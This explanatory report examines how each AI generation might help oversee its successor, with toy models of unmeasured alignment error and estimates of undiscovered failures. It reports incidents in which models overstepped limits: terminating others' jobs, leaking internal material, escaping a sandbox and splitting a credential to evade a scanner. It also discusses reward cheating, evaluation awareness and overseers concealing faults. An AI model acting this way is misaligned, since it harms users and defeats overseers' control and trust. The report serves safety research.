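# Using each AI generation to extend oversight to dimensions its predecessor left unmeasured

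## What it means to widen oversight from one AI generation to the next

AI developers already use their existing models to help build and test the next ones. Several plans for keeping advanced AI safe make this practice systematic. Once people trust one AI system, it helps them oversee a more capable one, and once they trust that one too, it helps them oversee the next. Much of this oversight consists of running existing tests. Widening oversight means finding ways the new system could misbehave that nobody has tested for yet, and building tools to detect them.

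Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can work alone on a computer for a day at a time. The model does well on the developer's tests for deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but the developer has no test for recklessness during a day-long task, such as deleting other people's files because they are in the way. Even if the scores are accurate, the developer can infer very little from them about whether the model would act recklessly.

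Something close to this happened at Anthropic, according to its April 2026 system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The company had assessed the model for deception, sycophancy and many other faults, and had held the first usable version back from most staff for 24 hours of extra testing. The worst behaviour appeared only afterwards, when staff used early versions for real work. When a researcher asked one version to end a single evaluation job that had stopped producing useful results, it ended everyone's similar jobs too, despite specific warnings to be careful. An early version also posted internal technical material on a public page against the user's intent. Anthropic uses "recklessness" loosely for such cases, where a model appears to ignore explicit or common-sense safety constraints. The company said this behaviour occurs in long sessions on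 network-connected computers, which are hard to imitate in its automated audits.

### The basic terms

A *dimension* is one respect in which a model's behaviour can depart from what its developers intend, such as deception or recklessness in long tasks. A dimension counts as measured if some instrument in use would reveal a fault along it, and as unmeasured otherwise. A test labelled "deception" does not make that dimension measured if it would miss deceptive behaviour.

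The instruments differ mainly in what they examine. An *evaluation* is a test, usually run before release, that scores a model's behaviour in set situations. For the day-long task, it might give the model a mock server full of other people's files and count the deletions. A *probe* is a small classifier that detects a property, such as deceptive intent, from the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A probe for recklessness could look for signs that the model represents a step as forbidden while taking it, and Anthropic's analysis of activations found such signs in a number of the Mythos incidents. A *monitor* checks a model's actions or written reasoning during training or use and flags suspect cases. For the day-long task, it would check the log of the real work.

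A *generation* is one released or internally used model, and its *successor* is the next, more capable model that it helps build or check. *Coverage* is the share of important dimensions that are measured.

Coverage is hard to compute. Nobody has a complete list of dimensions, so the denominator is a guess, and it depends on how finely one divides behaviour. One could describe the Mythos case as a failure to test recklessness at all, or as a failure to test it in long enough sessions. Under the definition above, the long-session fault was unmeasured in both descriptions because no instrument showed how severe it could get, but the two would give different counts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that developers have to rely on proxies because they cannot put a model in every environment it might meet. A claim about coverage is therefore an estimate, and a high number of tests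 is weak evidence for it.

### The loop, step by step

Here, generation N is the trusted model and N+1 is its successor. The loop starts with N looking for behaviour in N+1 that the existing tests would not catch. N can work as an *automated auditor*, an AI agent that converses with another model or sets it tasks to find faults, or it can read more logs from the successor's training and early use than any human team could. OpenAI does some of both, using AI agents to provoke misbehaviour and tracking the flags that monitoring raises during training.

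The search produces odd episodes, and N then has to propose what they have in common. A cancelled job and a leaked file may be two accidents or one tendency, and the choice determines what everyone looks for afterwards. Humans have to decide whether the proposed dimension describes a fault, because a fault is a departure from what the developers intend, and only the developers can settle what that is. The answer can be awkward when the behavior is something many users pay for, such as continuing to try after a first failure.

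Next N builds an instrument for the new dimension and validates it on known cases, where people already agree whether the fault was present. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) illustrates these stages. An internal model built for very long tasks had instructions to post its results only to Slack. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the restricted environment it ran in, and submitted the results to a public code repository. In another episode it split a login credential into fragments so a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the observed failures and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, since each step could look acceptable alone. To check the new safeguards, it replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved.

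The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI classed everything they missed as low in severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine if it hadn't timed out. An instrument's pass mark depends on such severity judgments. Known cases are also limited to problems that someone has already found. A developer can add cases by deliberately training flawed models, but their flaws will be ones the developer was able to imagine.

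Once the instrument works, N or its human colleagues correct the fault, usually by further training. OpenAI found that its model remembered instructions less well over long runs, and training it to remember them helped keep its behaviour in line. AI systems can already do much of this step. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed and ran training fixes for ten kinds of failure. The best of the agents' methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Benchmarks could already score all ten failures, so the agents did not have to find the failures or work out how to measure them.

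Finally, N+1 takes over and begins the search on N+2. The most important human decision comes at this point, when people must decide whether to trust N+1 as an overseer, a much bigger step than letting staff use it. Anthropic's research leadership reviewed a single combined recommendation before opening Mythos Preview to agentic use inside the company, but that check covered only acute dangers. There seems to be no agreed procedure for deciding whether to trust a model as an overseer. The alignment researchers asked in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* knew of no standard test of whether a model is ready to do alignment research.

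No developer has shown the whole loop running by itself. In its account of the long-horizon model, OpenAI does not credit any AI system with noticing the failures or designing the new evaluations. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI now automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The early steps, where someone decides what to look for, may be the last to be automated. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates designing benchmarks and metrics from running experiments. He says this design work is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research, and he can easily imagine AI automating the rest without it.

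### Two neighbouring tasks

Discussions of AI-assisted oversight often conflate widening coverage with two other tasks. The first is testing a known dimension more thoroughly. A developer with a deception benchmark can write more scenarios, add longer conversations, or, as Chen and colleagues did, check that a fix holds on a benchmark not used in training. Such work makes the measurement of deception more reliable but adds no new dimensions.

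The other is judging outputs that are too hard for people to judge unaided, usually called *scalable oversight*. AI assistants might help a person check a long proof, for example by pointing out its weakest step. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith considers it an open question how far such help can go, and finds it hard to see how it would let average online crowd workers evaluate new work in string theory.

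Scalable oversight helps when people know what to ask but cannot answer it, as with the proof. Adding a dimension addresses problems that no one has tested for, as with the cancelled evaluation jobs. Anyone who read the log could have seen that something had gone wrong, but no test had put a model in that position before staff did. A developer with excellent scalable oversight could still miss such a problem.

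The two do meet at one point. Whether a newly proposed dimension matters, and whether the instrument for it measures what it should, are themselves questions that people may find hard to judge. Carlsmith contrasts empirical alignment research, where experiments give feedback, with conceptual research, where evaluators mostly have to think it through, and much of the work of proposing dimensions looks conceptual. A generation that turned out plausible but idle dimensions would lengthen the list of tests without raising coverage, and its overseers might not notice. (Chen and colleagues cite a related warning from Bowkis and colleagues, that an automated researcher's errors can slip past flawed human judgement on tasks that are hard to supervise.)

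### Where the plan came from

The idea that each generation might help correct the next goes back at least to Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017). A corrigible system, in his broad sense, helps its overseers find out whether they built the right thing, correct mistakes and stay in control. Christiano argued that a sufficiently corrigible system will tend to become more so. An ordinary agent prefers to build agents that share its own preferences, so any distortion in them persists or gets worse, whereas a corrigible agent prefers to build agents that share the overseer's preferences. It may know those preferences only roughly, but it knows the overseer would want that knowledge to improve. He called the region of sufficiently corrigible systems a basin of attraction, and compared moving through it to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps slide back towards the middle.

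This argument is about what a system will try to do. If the argument holds, generation N has a reason to look for faults in N+1, but it may not be able to find them. Christiano cautioned that his account was informal, that some small changes to a mind would still lead it away from alignment, and that corrigibility learned in training does not by itself protect against failures in situations unlike the training. Whether alignment corrects itself in this way is still disputed.

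OpenAI made the idea a company programme in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, with 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date and a four-year deadline. In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike summarised the plan as training a roughly human-level alignment researcher and then asking it to work out how to align superintelligence. The announcement listed scalable oversight as a source of training signal. It separately listed an automated search for problematic behaviour and problematic internals as a way to validate the result, and it proposed testing the whole pipeline on models deliberately trained to be misaligned. The loop described above developed directly from the automated search.

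The plan survived the team's later collapse. Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic and, according to Transformer, still hopes for a model that matches human researchers at alignment work and that they trust more than themselves to do it. Carlsmith, who also works there, defines the goal more carefully. He uses Leike's phrase "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) to mean AI labour that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He distinguishes this from "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in checking the work. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) was presenting automation as the way for safety research to keep pace once AI begins to build itself.

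Christiano has become more pessimistic, at least about present methods. His lectures, which 80,000 Hours published with an introduction as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), describe training that produces models that cheat for high scores and sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly. He does not think any available fix is reliable yet.

### What correction leaves alone

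All of these plans share a weakness because training directly corrects only the faults that measurements detect. Error can therefore shrink on the measured dimensions while staying the same or growing on the others, and the developer's own figures will show only the improvement.

The essay *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* makes this objection to Christiano's picture directly, arguing that repeated testing and fixing will quickly deal with all the detectable problems and then run "out of fuel" before reaching the main ones. It compares the developer to a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake. Those tests will expose leaks and drag, but after that they reveal little about how the ship would handle a storm in mid-ocean ten years later. The essay adds that training against a visible fault may remove the cause or merely teach the model to pass the test, and the developer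 cannot tell which from the test alone. If the model has only learned to pass, the fault has moved from a measured dimension to an unmeasured one.

Mythos Preview shows a mild version of the pattern. Anthropic found that all the versions it had used were lower in risk than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on every assessment that isolated the model's propensities. Reckless acts were rare but tended to do more damage than those of less capable models. Anthropic attributes this to greater capability and new uses rather than to any decline in alignment, so it is not a clear case of worsening propensities, but it does show that a model can score well while its failures become more damaging. Anthropic then widened its tests. When it released Claude Opus 4.8, its alignment findings included reckless and destructive actions, which it reported were "substantially reduced" from the previous Opus model.

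An overseer may miss a mistake in its successor because it makes the same mistake itself, a *shared error*. Transformer warns that models which shape the next generation will pass on their blind spots. Coverage can also fall even if no test is withdrawn, because a model's recognition that it is being tested, called *evaluation awareness*, can make its test behaviour unrepresentative. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite, Anthropic found evidence that Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility that it was being tested. OpenAI notes that an environment that seems realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next, so a dimension measured for N may need measuring again for N+1.

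The essay on the corrigibility basin grants that each fault caught and repaired improves the odds somewhat, but disputes how far they improve before levelling off. That depends largely on how quickly each generation extends measurement to new dimensions and how quickly error grows along those still unmeasured.

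## A numerical model of measured and unmeasured alignment error

The equation below illustrates how those two speeds trade off. It is original to this report, and its numbers are invented. It helps identify which quantities matter and how sharply the outcome depends on them, but it is not evidence about where real AI development stands. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* is among the fuller published models of this trade-off. It compares growth in the ways to fail with growth in the tools for detecting and fixing those failures.

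### From one generation to the next

Let E(n) stand for the total error along generation n's unmeasured dimensions, in arbitrary units. Before the successor arrives, the search brings a share p of that error under measurement. This is the *discovery rate*, and the equation assumes that developers correct everything they discover. The rest carries over to the successor, multiplied by b, the *drift factor*. This factor might exceed 1 because a more capable model does more damage with the same bad habit, or because training rewards a habit that no test penalises. Building the successor also introduces some new error, a. The result is

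E(n+1) = b(1 − p)E(n) + a

Strictly, p is the chance that an unmeasured dimension becomes measured within one generation. Treating it as the share of unmeasured error that becomes measured is accurate on average if large faults are no easier to find than small ones. Large faults probably are easier to find, so the equation may slightly underestimate that share.

If the error settles at a level E*, then E(n+1) and E(n) both equal E*, and solving the equation gives E* = a / (1 − b(1 − p)). Each generation multiplies the distance between E and E* by b(1 − p). If that factor is below 1, which means p exceeds 1 − 1/b, E approaches E* from any starting point. Otherwise, E grows without limit as long as new error keeps arriving.

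With b = 1.5, the threshold for p is one third. Suppose a = 0.1 and the starting error is 0.1. If p = 0.6, old error shrinks by 40% a generation, and the total rises to 0.16, 0.20 and 0.22 over the first three generations before settling at 0.25. If p = 0.2, old error grows by 20% a generation, with another 0.1 added each time, and the total reaches 0.99 after five generations. The threshold rises with b, from about 9% when b = 1.1 to two thirds when b = 3.

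If b is below 1, the error stays bounded even when nobody discovers anything. Christiano's argument about corrigibility, if correct, would imply roughly this. The essay that calls his basin of attraction misleading in effect casts doubt on both the claim that b is below 1 and the claim that p stays high once the easy faults are gone.

Staying bounded is also a weak guarantee, because the error can settle at a high level. With b = 1.5 and a = 0.1, it settles at 0.25 for p = 0.6, at 1 for p = 0.4 and at 4 for p = 0.35. All three discovery rates keep the error bounded, but the lowest leaves sixteen times as much error as the highest. A developer whose discovery rate is just above the threshold could therefore have a dangerous model even though its figures are stable.

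### When new dimensions keep arriving

So far the new error in each generation has been constant. A more capable model can do new kinds of things, though, and so has new ways to go wrong: a model that cannot send email cannot leak files by email. (*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a related "measurability gap" between what AI agents can execute and what humans can verify.)

Suppose the number of dimensions grows by a factor c each generation. New ones arrive unmeasured, and the search finds a share p of the unmeasured ones that were already there. If generation n has N dimensions, U of them unmeasured, its successor has cN dimensions, and the number unmeasured is (1 − p)U + (c − 1)N. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the new unmeasured share. Writing u for U/N, the share stops changing when cu = (1 − p)u + (c − 1), which gives

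u = (c − 1) / (c − 1 + p)

With p = 0.5, the unmeasured share tends to 50% for c = 1.5 and to about 17% for c = 1.1. Coverage therefore never collapses in this version as long as p does not fall, even if new dimensions appear quickly.

The absolute number of unmeasured dimensions still grows. If there are 100 dimensions at the start, half of them unmeasured, and c = 1.5 and p = 0.5, the developer can truthfully report 50% coverage at every release. But the number unmeasured grows from 50 to 75 to about 113, and reaches about 380 after five generations. With c = 1.1, the number grows by only 10% a generation in the long run, doubling in a little over seven generations. Whether the percentage or the number matters more depends on how harm arises. If one severe fault is enough to cause a disaster, the number matters more, and it grows even when the percentage stays constant.

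In the first equation, if the new error a rises by 10% a generation along with the number of dimensions, total unmeasured error eventually rises by 10% a generation too, even with p = 0.6 and b = 1.5, which are well clear of the earlier threshold.

Holding p constant also requires the search to find more new dimensions each generation. In the example with 100 dimensions, it has to find 25 in the first generation, 37 or 38 in the second and 56 in the third. If it stays at 25 a generation, developers will have measured only 175 of 759 dimensions after five generations, and coverage will have fallen from 50% to 23%. A human team of fixed size would probably fall behind in this way. The best argument for giving the search to AI systems is that their capacity for it might grow with the problem. Whether it grows fast enough is an empirical question. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026),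 a mathematical treatment of a race between capabilities and oversight, suggests measuring the returns to oversight research as well as its budget.

### When the overseer is itself flawed

Generation n carries its own unmeasured error while it searches for faults in its successor. It may miss mistakes that it also makes, skip the tedious parts of the search or, at worst, conceal what it finds. The simplest way to represent this is to let the discovery rate fall as the error rises, say p = 0.6 − 0.2E, stopping at zero. With b = 1.5 and a = 0.1 as before, the equation becomes

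E(n+1) = 1.5(0.4 + 0.2E)E + 0.1 = 0.3E² + 0.6E + 0.1

where E on the right is short for E(n). Setting both sides equal to E and multiplying by ten gives 3E² − 4E + 1 = 0, or (3E − 1)(E − 1) = 0. There are now two levels at which the error stays put, 1/3 and 1. They behave differently because the slope of the right-hand side, 0.6 + 0.6E, is 0.8 at the lower level and 1.2 at the upper one. A small deviation from 1/3 shrinks by a fifth each generation, so the error returns there. A small deviation from 1 grows by a fifth, which makes 1 a tipping point. Below it the error drifts back down towards 1/3, and above it the error runs away.

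| Generation | E, starting at 0.8 | p | E, starting at 1.2 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 1.32 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 1.42 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 1.55 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 2.08 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 3.77 | 0 |

The runs differ very little for the first generation or two. In the bad run, the discovery rate p starts at 0.36, above the one-third threshold, so a developer relying on the earlier rule would conclude that all was well. The rule fails here because it requires a fixed p, and p falls as the error rises.

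Developers cannot observe E. At best they see the error that the search uncovers, which is p times E. In the good run, this discovered error falls steadily from 0.35 to 0.27 over eight generations. In the bad run, it stays around 0.44 for five generations, drops to 0.19 by the seventh and reaches zero by the eighth, because the overseer no longer finds any. A fall in discovered error is therefore compatible with both outcomes, and in the bad run it falls fastest when alignment is worst.

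The safe region is also sensitive to the drift factor. If the factor rises from 1.5 to 1.6, the stable level rises to 0.5 and the tipping point falls to 0.625. At 1.65 neither exists, and the error grows without limit from any starting point. A second search that does not depend on the overseer's own alignment, such as one by human auditors or a separately trained model, would remove the tipping point if it could keep p at 0.5 or above. Even a run that started at 1.2 would then come back down to 1/3.

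### Uneven search, partial repair and linked faults

The equation uses one discovery rate for all dimensions, which probably makes the developer's position look better than it is. Suppose half the dimensions have p = 0.9 because they show up in short conversations, and the other half have p = 0.1 because they show up only in day-long work. The average is 0.5, well above one third. In the easy half, b(1 − p) is 0.15, so existing error falls by 85% a generation before any new error is added. In the hard half it is 1.35, so existing error grows by 35%. If each half starts at 0.125 and gains 0.05 a generation, after five generations the easy half has settled near 0.06 and the hard half has passed 1. Nearly all the remaining error is then in the hard half, so the average discovery rate, weighted by remaining error, has dropped to about 0.14. A developer should therefore worry more about the lowest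 discovery rate among the serious dimensions than about the average.

The equation also assumes that developers fix every error they find. If they fix only half, a discovery rate of 0.6 removes 30% of the unmeasured error, and with b = 1.5 the error diverges. Finding a fault without fixing it still helps, because developers can then restrict how people use the model. Repairs that only teach the model to pass the new test are worse than leaving a known fault unfixed, because they put the error back into E.

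Finally, the equation ignores links between dimensions. If recklessness and deception have a common cause, correcting one may reduce the other, and the drift factor for the unmeasured one could fall below 1. Links can also do harm, for instance if training a model to report fewer problems makes it look both more honest and more careful. Only experiments can settle which kind is more common. Allowing for links would mean replacing the single number b with a table of each dimension's effect on every other. Some combinations of effects could then make error grow even where each dimension seemed safe alone.

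### Estimating what a search has not yet found

Nobody has measured p for a real developer. EleutherAI suggests running newer audits on older models to estimate what fraction of the models' misbehaviour was caught by audits at the time. This would estimate coverage only in retrospect, but a series of such estimates would show how fast coverage was growing.

The results of a search also give some evidence about what it missed. Suppose an automated auditor reports 200 faults in a model, people sort them into kinds, and 12 kinds occur only once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next fault will be of a new kind is 12/200, or 6%. This is because a fault found after the other 199 would have been of a new kind only if its kind occurs once, which is true of 12 of the 200. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

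The 6% is a share of future findings, which weights each kind of fault by how often the search meets it, so it could reflect one missing kind or fifty. The estimate is also imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a standard guarantee for it that holds whatever the underlying frequencies are. For 200 findings and 95% confidence, the margin is about 36 percentage points, so the guarantee only rules out a true figure above 42%. Typical errors are much smaller than this worst case, but guaranteeing a margin of three points would take more than 28,000 findings. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), which adapts the method to estimate how much a language model knows beyond what it has shown, uses a smoothed estimate because the plain one has extremely high variance.

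Software testers have used the method for longer than AI auditors. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares bug-hunting to an ecological survey in which each kind of program behaviour is a species. The survey uses a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. If the fuzzer has found no bugs, the tester can count the paths it has exercised through the code and estimate the chance of finding a new one. A new bug that requires a new path cannot be more likely than a new path, so this estimate gives a rough ceiling on the remaining risk. Böhme tried this on six open-source programs over a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing and found the estimates reasonably accurate.

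The calculation can fail when findings are linked. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) shows this with a made-up program that, on its hundredth run, enters a rarely used branch and reaches about a thousand new pieces of code at once. The number of pieces seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the Good-Turing estimate becomes 10.21, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain something seen only once, which gives 3 out of 100. On real programs, this cut the typical error to a fifth of its previous size. The same problem can arise in AI audits because one disastrous session can reveal several new faults together. If the 200 in the earlier example were sessions, and all 12 rare kinds came from the same three sessions, the better estimate would be 3 out of 200, or 1.5%.

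*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea directly to AI agents. The researchers wanted a rule for when a developer can stop testing. Checking an ordinary estimate repeatedly and stopping at the first good reading would bias the result, so they constructed an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it. They took 5,001 sessions of real people using coding agents, had an AI judge describe the failures, and used software to group the descriptions into 538 categories. They then drew sessions at random from this collection to compare their bound with the true value.

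The chance that the next session would contain a new kind of failure started at around 15% and fell slowly to below 10%. Every failure is new at the start, so the 15% is the overall failure rate. When the chance had fallen to 10%, about two thirds of failures were still of a new kind. Certifying that the chance was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average, each with a correct label for whether it had failed. A second scheme was also tested, in which an AI judge labels every session and only some of its labels are checked against the correct ones. It needed fewer correct labels (896) but more sessions (8,943).

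These figures depend heavily on how finely one divides failures. With 538 categories for at most 1,033 failed sessions, many categories were bound to be rare. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this effect in data from wearable motion sensors. It divides the same recordings first into 14 activities, then into 44 combinations of activity and sensor tilt, then into 78 that also include intensity. The share of cases in categories with too few examples rose each time. At a still finer division, about 95% of cases fell into categories with fewer than five examples. A developer could therefore make the unseen share look smaller by using broader categories, and a critic could do the reverse.

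Li and colleagues also point out that their bound does not account for severity. A rare failure that deletes a company's records counts the same as a rare formatting error. Their proof also assumes that the chance of a new failure only falls as tests accumulate, which is true for a fixed system facing a fixed mix of tasks. A successor is a different system, and people will give it different tasks, so a bound established for generation N does not carry over to N+1.

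The worst limitation is that the estimate does not cover behaviour the search cannot bring out. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, stress that the formula's meaning depends on who does the sampling. It estimates the probability that the next user will meet an undiscovered defect only if the reports come from a representative group of users; applied to a fuzzer's results, it estimates that probability for the fuzzer. (The estimate is an upper bound only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 50 reports, it fell below the true figure in 43% of trials.) An automated auditor that holds only short conversations therefore gives an estimate only for short conversations. If it keeps going until every kind of fault it has found has turned up at least twice, the estimate will be zero,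 even though the model may still destroy other people's files eight hours into a real task.

Evaluation awareness creates the same gap even when the tasks are realistic. Shared error creates it later, when a fault is visible during the audit but is not counted. The partial-checking scheme that Li and colleagues tested can cope with an unreliable AI judge only if every true failure has some chance of being checked by someone who would recognise it. If the checker has the same blind spot as the judge, that condition is not met, and more testing will not reveal the problem.

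## Published theories of whether oversight can grow as fast as capability

The discovery rate and the drift factor were inputs to the numerical model. The published theories are attempts to explain what would determine them, especially whether AI help with oversight will grow along with the systems that need overseeing. Their answers differ largely because of different assumptions about that help.

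### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith's picture, the simplest, compares a developer's *capability frontier*, the most powerful system it has built, with its *safety range*, the level of capability it knows how to make safe. The alignment problem is roughly to keep the frontier inside the safety range up to superintelligence.

AI labour can affect both the capability frontier and the safety range. In what Carlsmith calls the AI capability feedback loop, models do AI research that raises the frontier, and the more capable models that result do still more of the research. In the AI safety feedback loop, models help with alignment research, risk evaluation and coordination between people, which either extends the safety range or slows the frontier's advance. He thinks the safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or restrain it. If developers automate capability research and leave safety to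 humans, the frontier accelerates while the safety range grows only as fast as humans can work.

Carlsmith presents this as a toy model with a single developer. An important complication is that a developer can misjudge its own safety range. If it has measured deception but not recklessness in day-long tasks, it may believe a new model is inside the range when it isn't, and both loops will appear to be working well.

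### Monitoring against evasion

The non-profit research group EleutherAI models a similar race with equations. It divides the AI labour that builds future AI into two pools. Cooperative labour helps people oversee the next generation and tends to produce successors that do the same. Uncooperative labour involves behaviour that a later, better audit would flag, and tends to produce successors that behave the same way. EleutherAI sorts labour by task, so a model that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks contributes to both pools.

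Four quantities change over time:

- q is the uncooperative share of AI labour, 5% at the start.
- H is human labour divided by AI labour. It starts at 5 and halves each time AI labour doubles.
- m is the stock of monitoring, meaning the accumulated audits, monitors and fixes for known kinds of misbehaviour, per unit of AI labour.
- e is the stock of whatever hides misbehaviour, also per unit of AI labour. It includes deliberate evasion and the plain difficulty of watching larger, stranger systems.

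With the central estimates filled in and rounded, new uncooperative labour appears at the rate

U = (1 − f)(0.062(1 − q + H) + q)

The 0.062 is *leakage*, the fraction of well-meant work by humans and cooperative AI that accidentally produces uncooperative AI. The last q is uncooperative labour reproducing itself. The factor 1 − f removes the share f that developers have both found and fixed. The other quantities then change as follows, where P is all new labour of either kind:

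q changes at the rate 1.75(U/P − q)

m changes at the rate (1 − q + H)/P − m

e changes at the rate 1 + 2q/P − e

The first of these moves q towards the uncooperative share of new labour. The −m and −e at the end of the other two represent dilution, as old monitoring and old hiding places matter less when AI labour grows. Monitoring covers a fraction m/(m + e) of current misbehaviour, and in the long run developers have fixed about 56% of the misbehaviour it covers.

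These equations measure time by the growth of AI labour rather than in years. One unit passes each time AI labour grows by a factor of about 2.7, so a faster takeoff follows the same path but finishes sooner. This depends on human and AI work speeding up and slowing down together. A slowdown that left human overseers working at full speed would put the developer on a different path.

In the equations for m and e, oversight that falls behind also loses the AI labour it depends on. Once H is small, nearly all monitoring comes from cooperative AI. When a unit of AI labour turns uncooperative, it stops adding to m and starts adding to e. It counts double in e because EleutherAI assumes that each unit of labour achieves more in evasion than in monitoring. Coverage then falls, developers fix less, and more of the next generation is uncooperative.

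With no uncooperative labour, m and e both settle at about 1 and coverage is 50%. On the central path, q ends up at about 25%, m at 0.78 and e at 1.52. Coverage is then only 34%, and the share that developers have found and fixed is 19% instead of 28%. If coverage had stayed at 50% throughout, q would have ended up at about 16% under the same equations, so the difference between 16% and 25% comes from the lost monitoring.

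On the central path, the uncooperative share passes 10%, which EleutherAI treats somewhat arbitrarily as the high-risk line, when AI labour is about ten times human labour. There is no abrupt change when AI labour overtakes human labour. Even with a better human team at the start, the system converges to the same level, because human work becomes a tiny part of the total.

### What the 25% depends on

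It depends on a good deal. EleutherAI looked for single changes that would keep the uncooperative share below 10%:

| Quantity | Central value | Where the value comes from | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage from cooperative AI | 6.2% | Inferred from current misbehaviour rates | Halve it |
| Reproduction of uncooperative labour, relative to cooperative | 1 | Starting assumption | Reduce to below 0.7 |
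| Monitoring output, relative to evasion and growing complexity | Evasion twice as productive | Judgement | Triple monitoring |
| Rate of fixing documented faults | 1.27 per unit of the clock | Audit scores in five Anthropic model cards | Multiply by six |

Two of the four central values have almost no data behind them. EleutherAI has no strong reason for setting evasion's advantage at 2, or for ruling out 10. The 50% starting coverage is also uncertain. It is based on experiments in which monitors caught between about 30% and 90% of hidden side tasks, and on organisations' record of detecting intrusions into their own computers.

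The 1 in the equation for e is the most important number for the question of new dimensions. It represents the new ways to fail that appear just because AI systems are doing more. EleutherAI chose it so that coverage in a fully cooperative world would stay at its present 50%, and acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that present coverage is in balance. Oversight in that world therefore grows as fast as capability by assumption, and the model calculates how far uncooperative labour upsets the balance. If the 1 becomes a 2 with everything else unchanged, there is no plateau and q climbs towards 100%.

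The calibration also raises the uncooperative share by treating all the misbehaviour that developers observe today as self-propagating, although EleutherAI accepts that most of it is bad at propagating itself. This crudely allows for a future in which misbehaviour spreads more effectively. If only a tenth of it is self-propagating, the uncooperative share ends up near 1.5%. EleutherAI's plain-language companion, *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, describes the effect of misbehaviour no longer needing human help as the single most important thing to understand.

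When EleutherAI drew seven of the uncertain quantities at random from ranges it considered plausible, 35% of the simulated futures stayed below the 10% line. That figure depends on the chosen ranges, so it is hard to treat as a probability. Letting leakage and self-propagation fluctuate over time lowered the share to between 20% and 29%, because temporary bad periods can do lasting damage while good ones add little safety.

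Some conclusions depend less on the exact numbers. Faster repair helps only up to a point, because developers can only fix faults they have found. Even extremely high fix rates left the uncooperative share at about 8%, which is a reason to put resources into finding new faults as well as repairing known ones. Low misbehaviour figures were also weak evidence of safety. Among simulated futures where observed misbehaviour was at or below today's level when AI labour matched human labour, 60% ended well, against 29% of the others. But for every simulated future that ended well, there was one that ended badly whose observed misbehaviour rate stayed within two percentage points of the good one's indefinitely.

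The model has passed one empirical check so far. It predicts that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in the same older AI system, and Anthropic's model cards tend to show this. But any theory in which audits improve would predict the same thing, so the result is weak evidence about whether oversight is keeping up with capability.

### The measurability gap

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu compare the cost of automating each task in the economy with the cost of verifying the result. Automation gets cheaper as computing power grows, but the cost of verification depends mainly on how long the outcome takes to become clear and how experienced the human checker is. A compiler exposes a coding error in milliseconds, while an investment may take years to go wrong.

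An agent can profitably do a task when automating it costs less than a human wage. People can affordably verify a task when checking it costs less than the budget for checking. The *measurability gap*, D, is the share of tasks that agents can profitably do minus the share that people can affordably verify. If agents can do 70% of tasks and people can verify 45%, D is 0.25. (This can understate the problem. If only 35 of the 45 points are tasks that agents do, the unverified part of the agents' work is 35 points, and the paper tracks that quantity separately.)

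Catalini, Hui and Wu expect the gap between what agents can do and what people can verify to widen. More computing power lets agents do more tasks. People learn to judge work partly by doing it, so as agents take over routine tasks, fewer people gain the experience needed to verify it. Simulated practice could make up for the loss if someone pays for it. The same worry would apply to alignment research if junior researchers stopped running their own experiments.

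The gap then feeds into alignment. Let t be the degree of alignment, from 0 to 1, let T be the human effort spent on oversight, and let h be the sensitivity of alignment to the gap. Oversight closes part of the remaining distance to full alignment, which contributes T(1 − t). Drift erodes the alignment that exists, which takes away thD. Together these give

rate of change of t = T − t(T + hD)

Alignment stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, so the steady state is T/(T + hD). If T and h are both 1, and agents do 70% of tasks while people can verify 45%, D is 0.25 and alignment settles at 1/1.25, or 0.80. If agents then go on to do 95% of tasks while people can still verify only 45%, D doubles to 0.5 and alignment settles at 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Getting back to 0.80 would take twice the oversight effort, T. The paper treats T as a share of a fixed budget of human time, so beyond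 some point only better tools could supply the increase.

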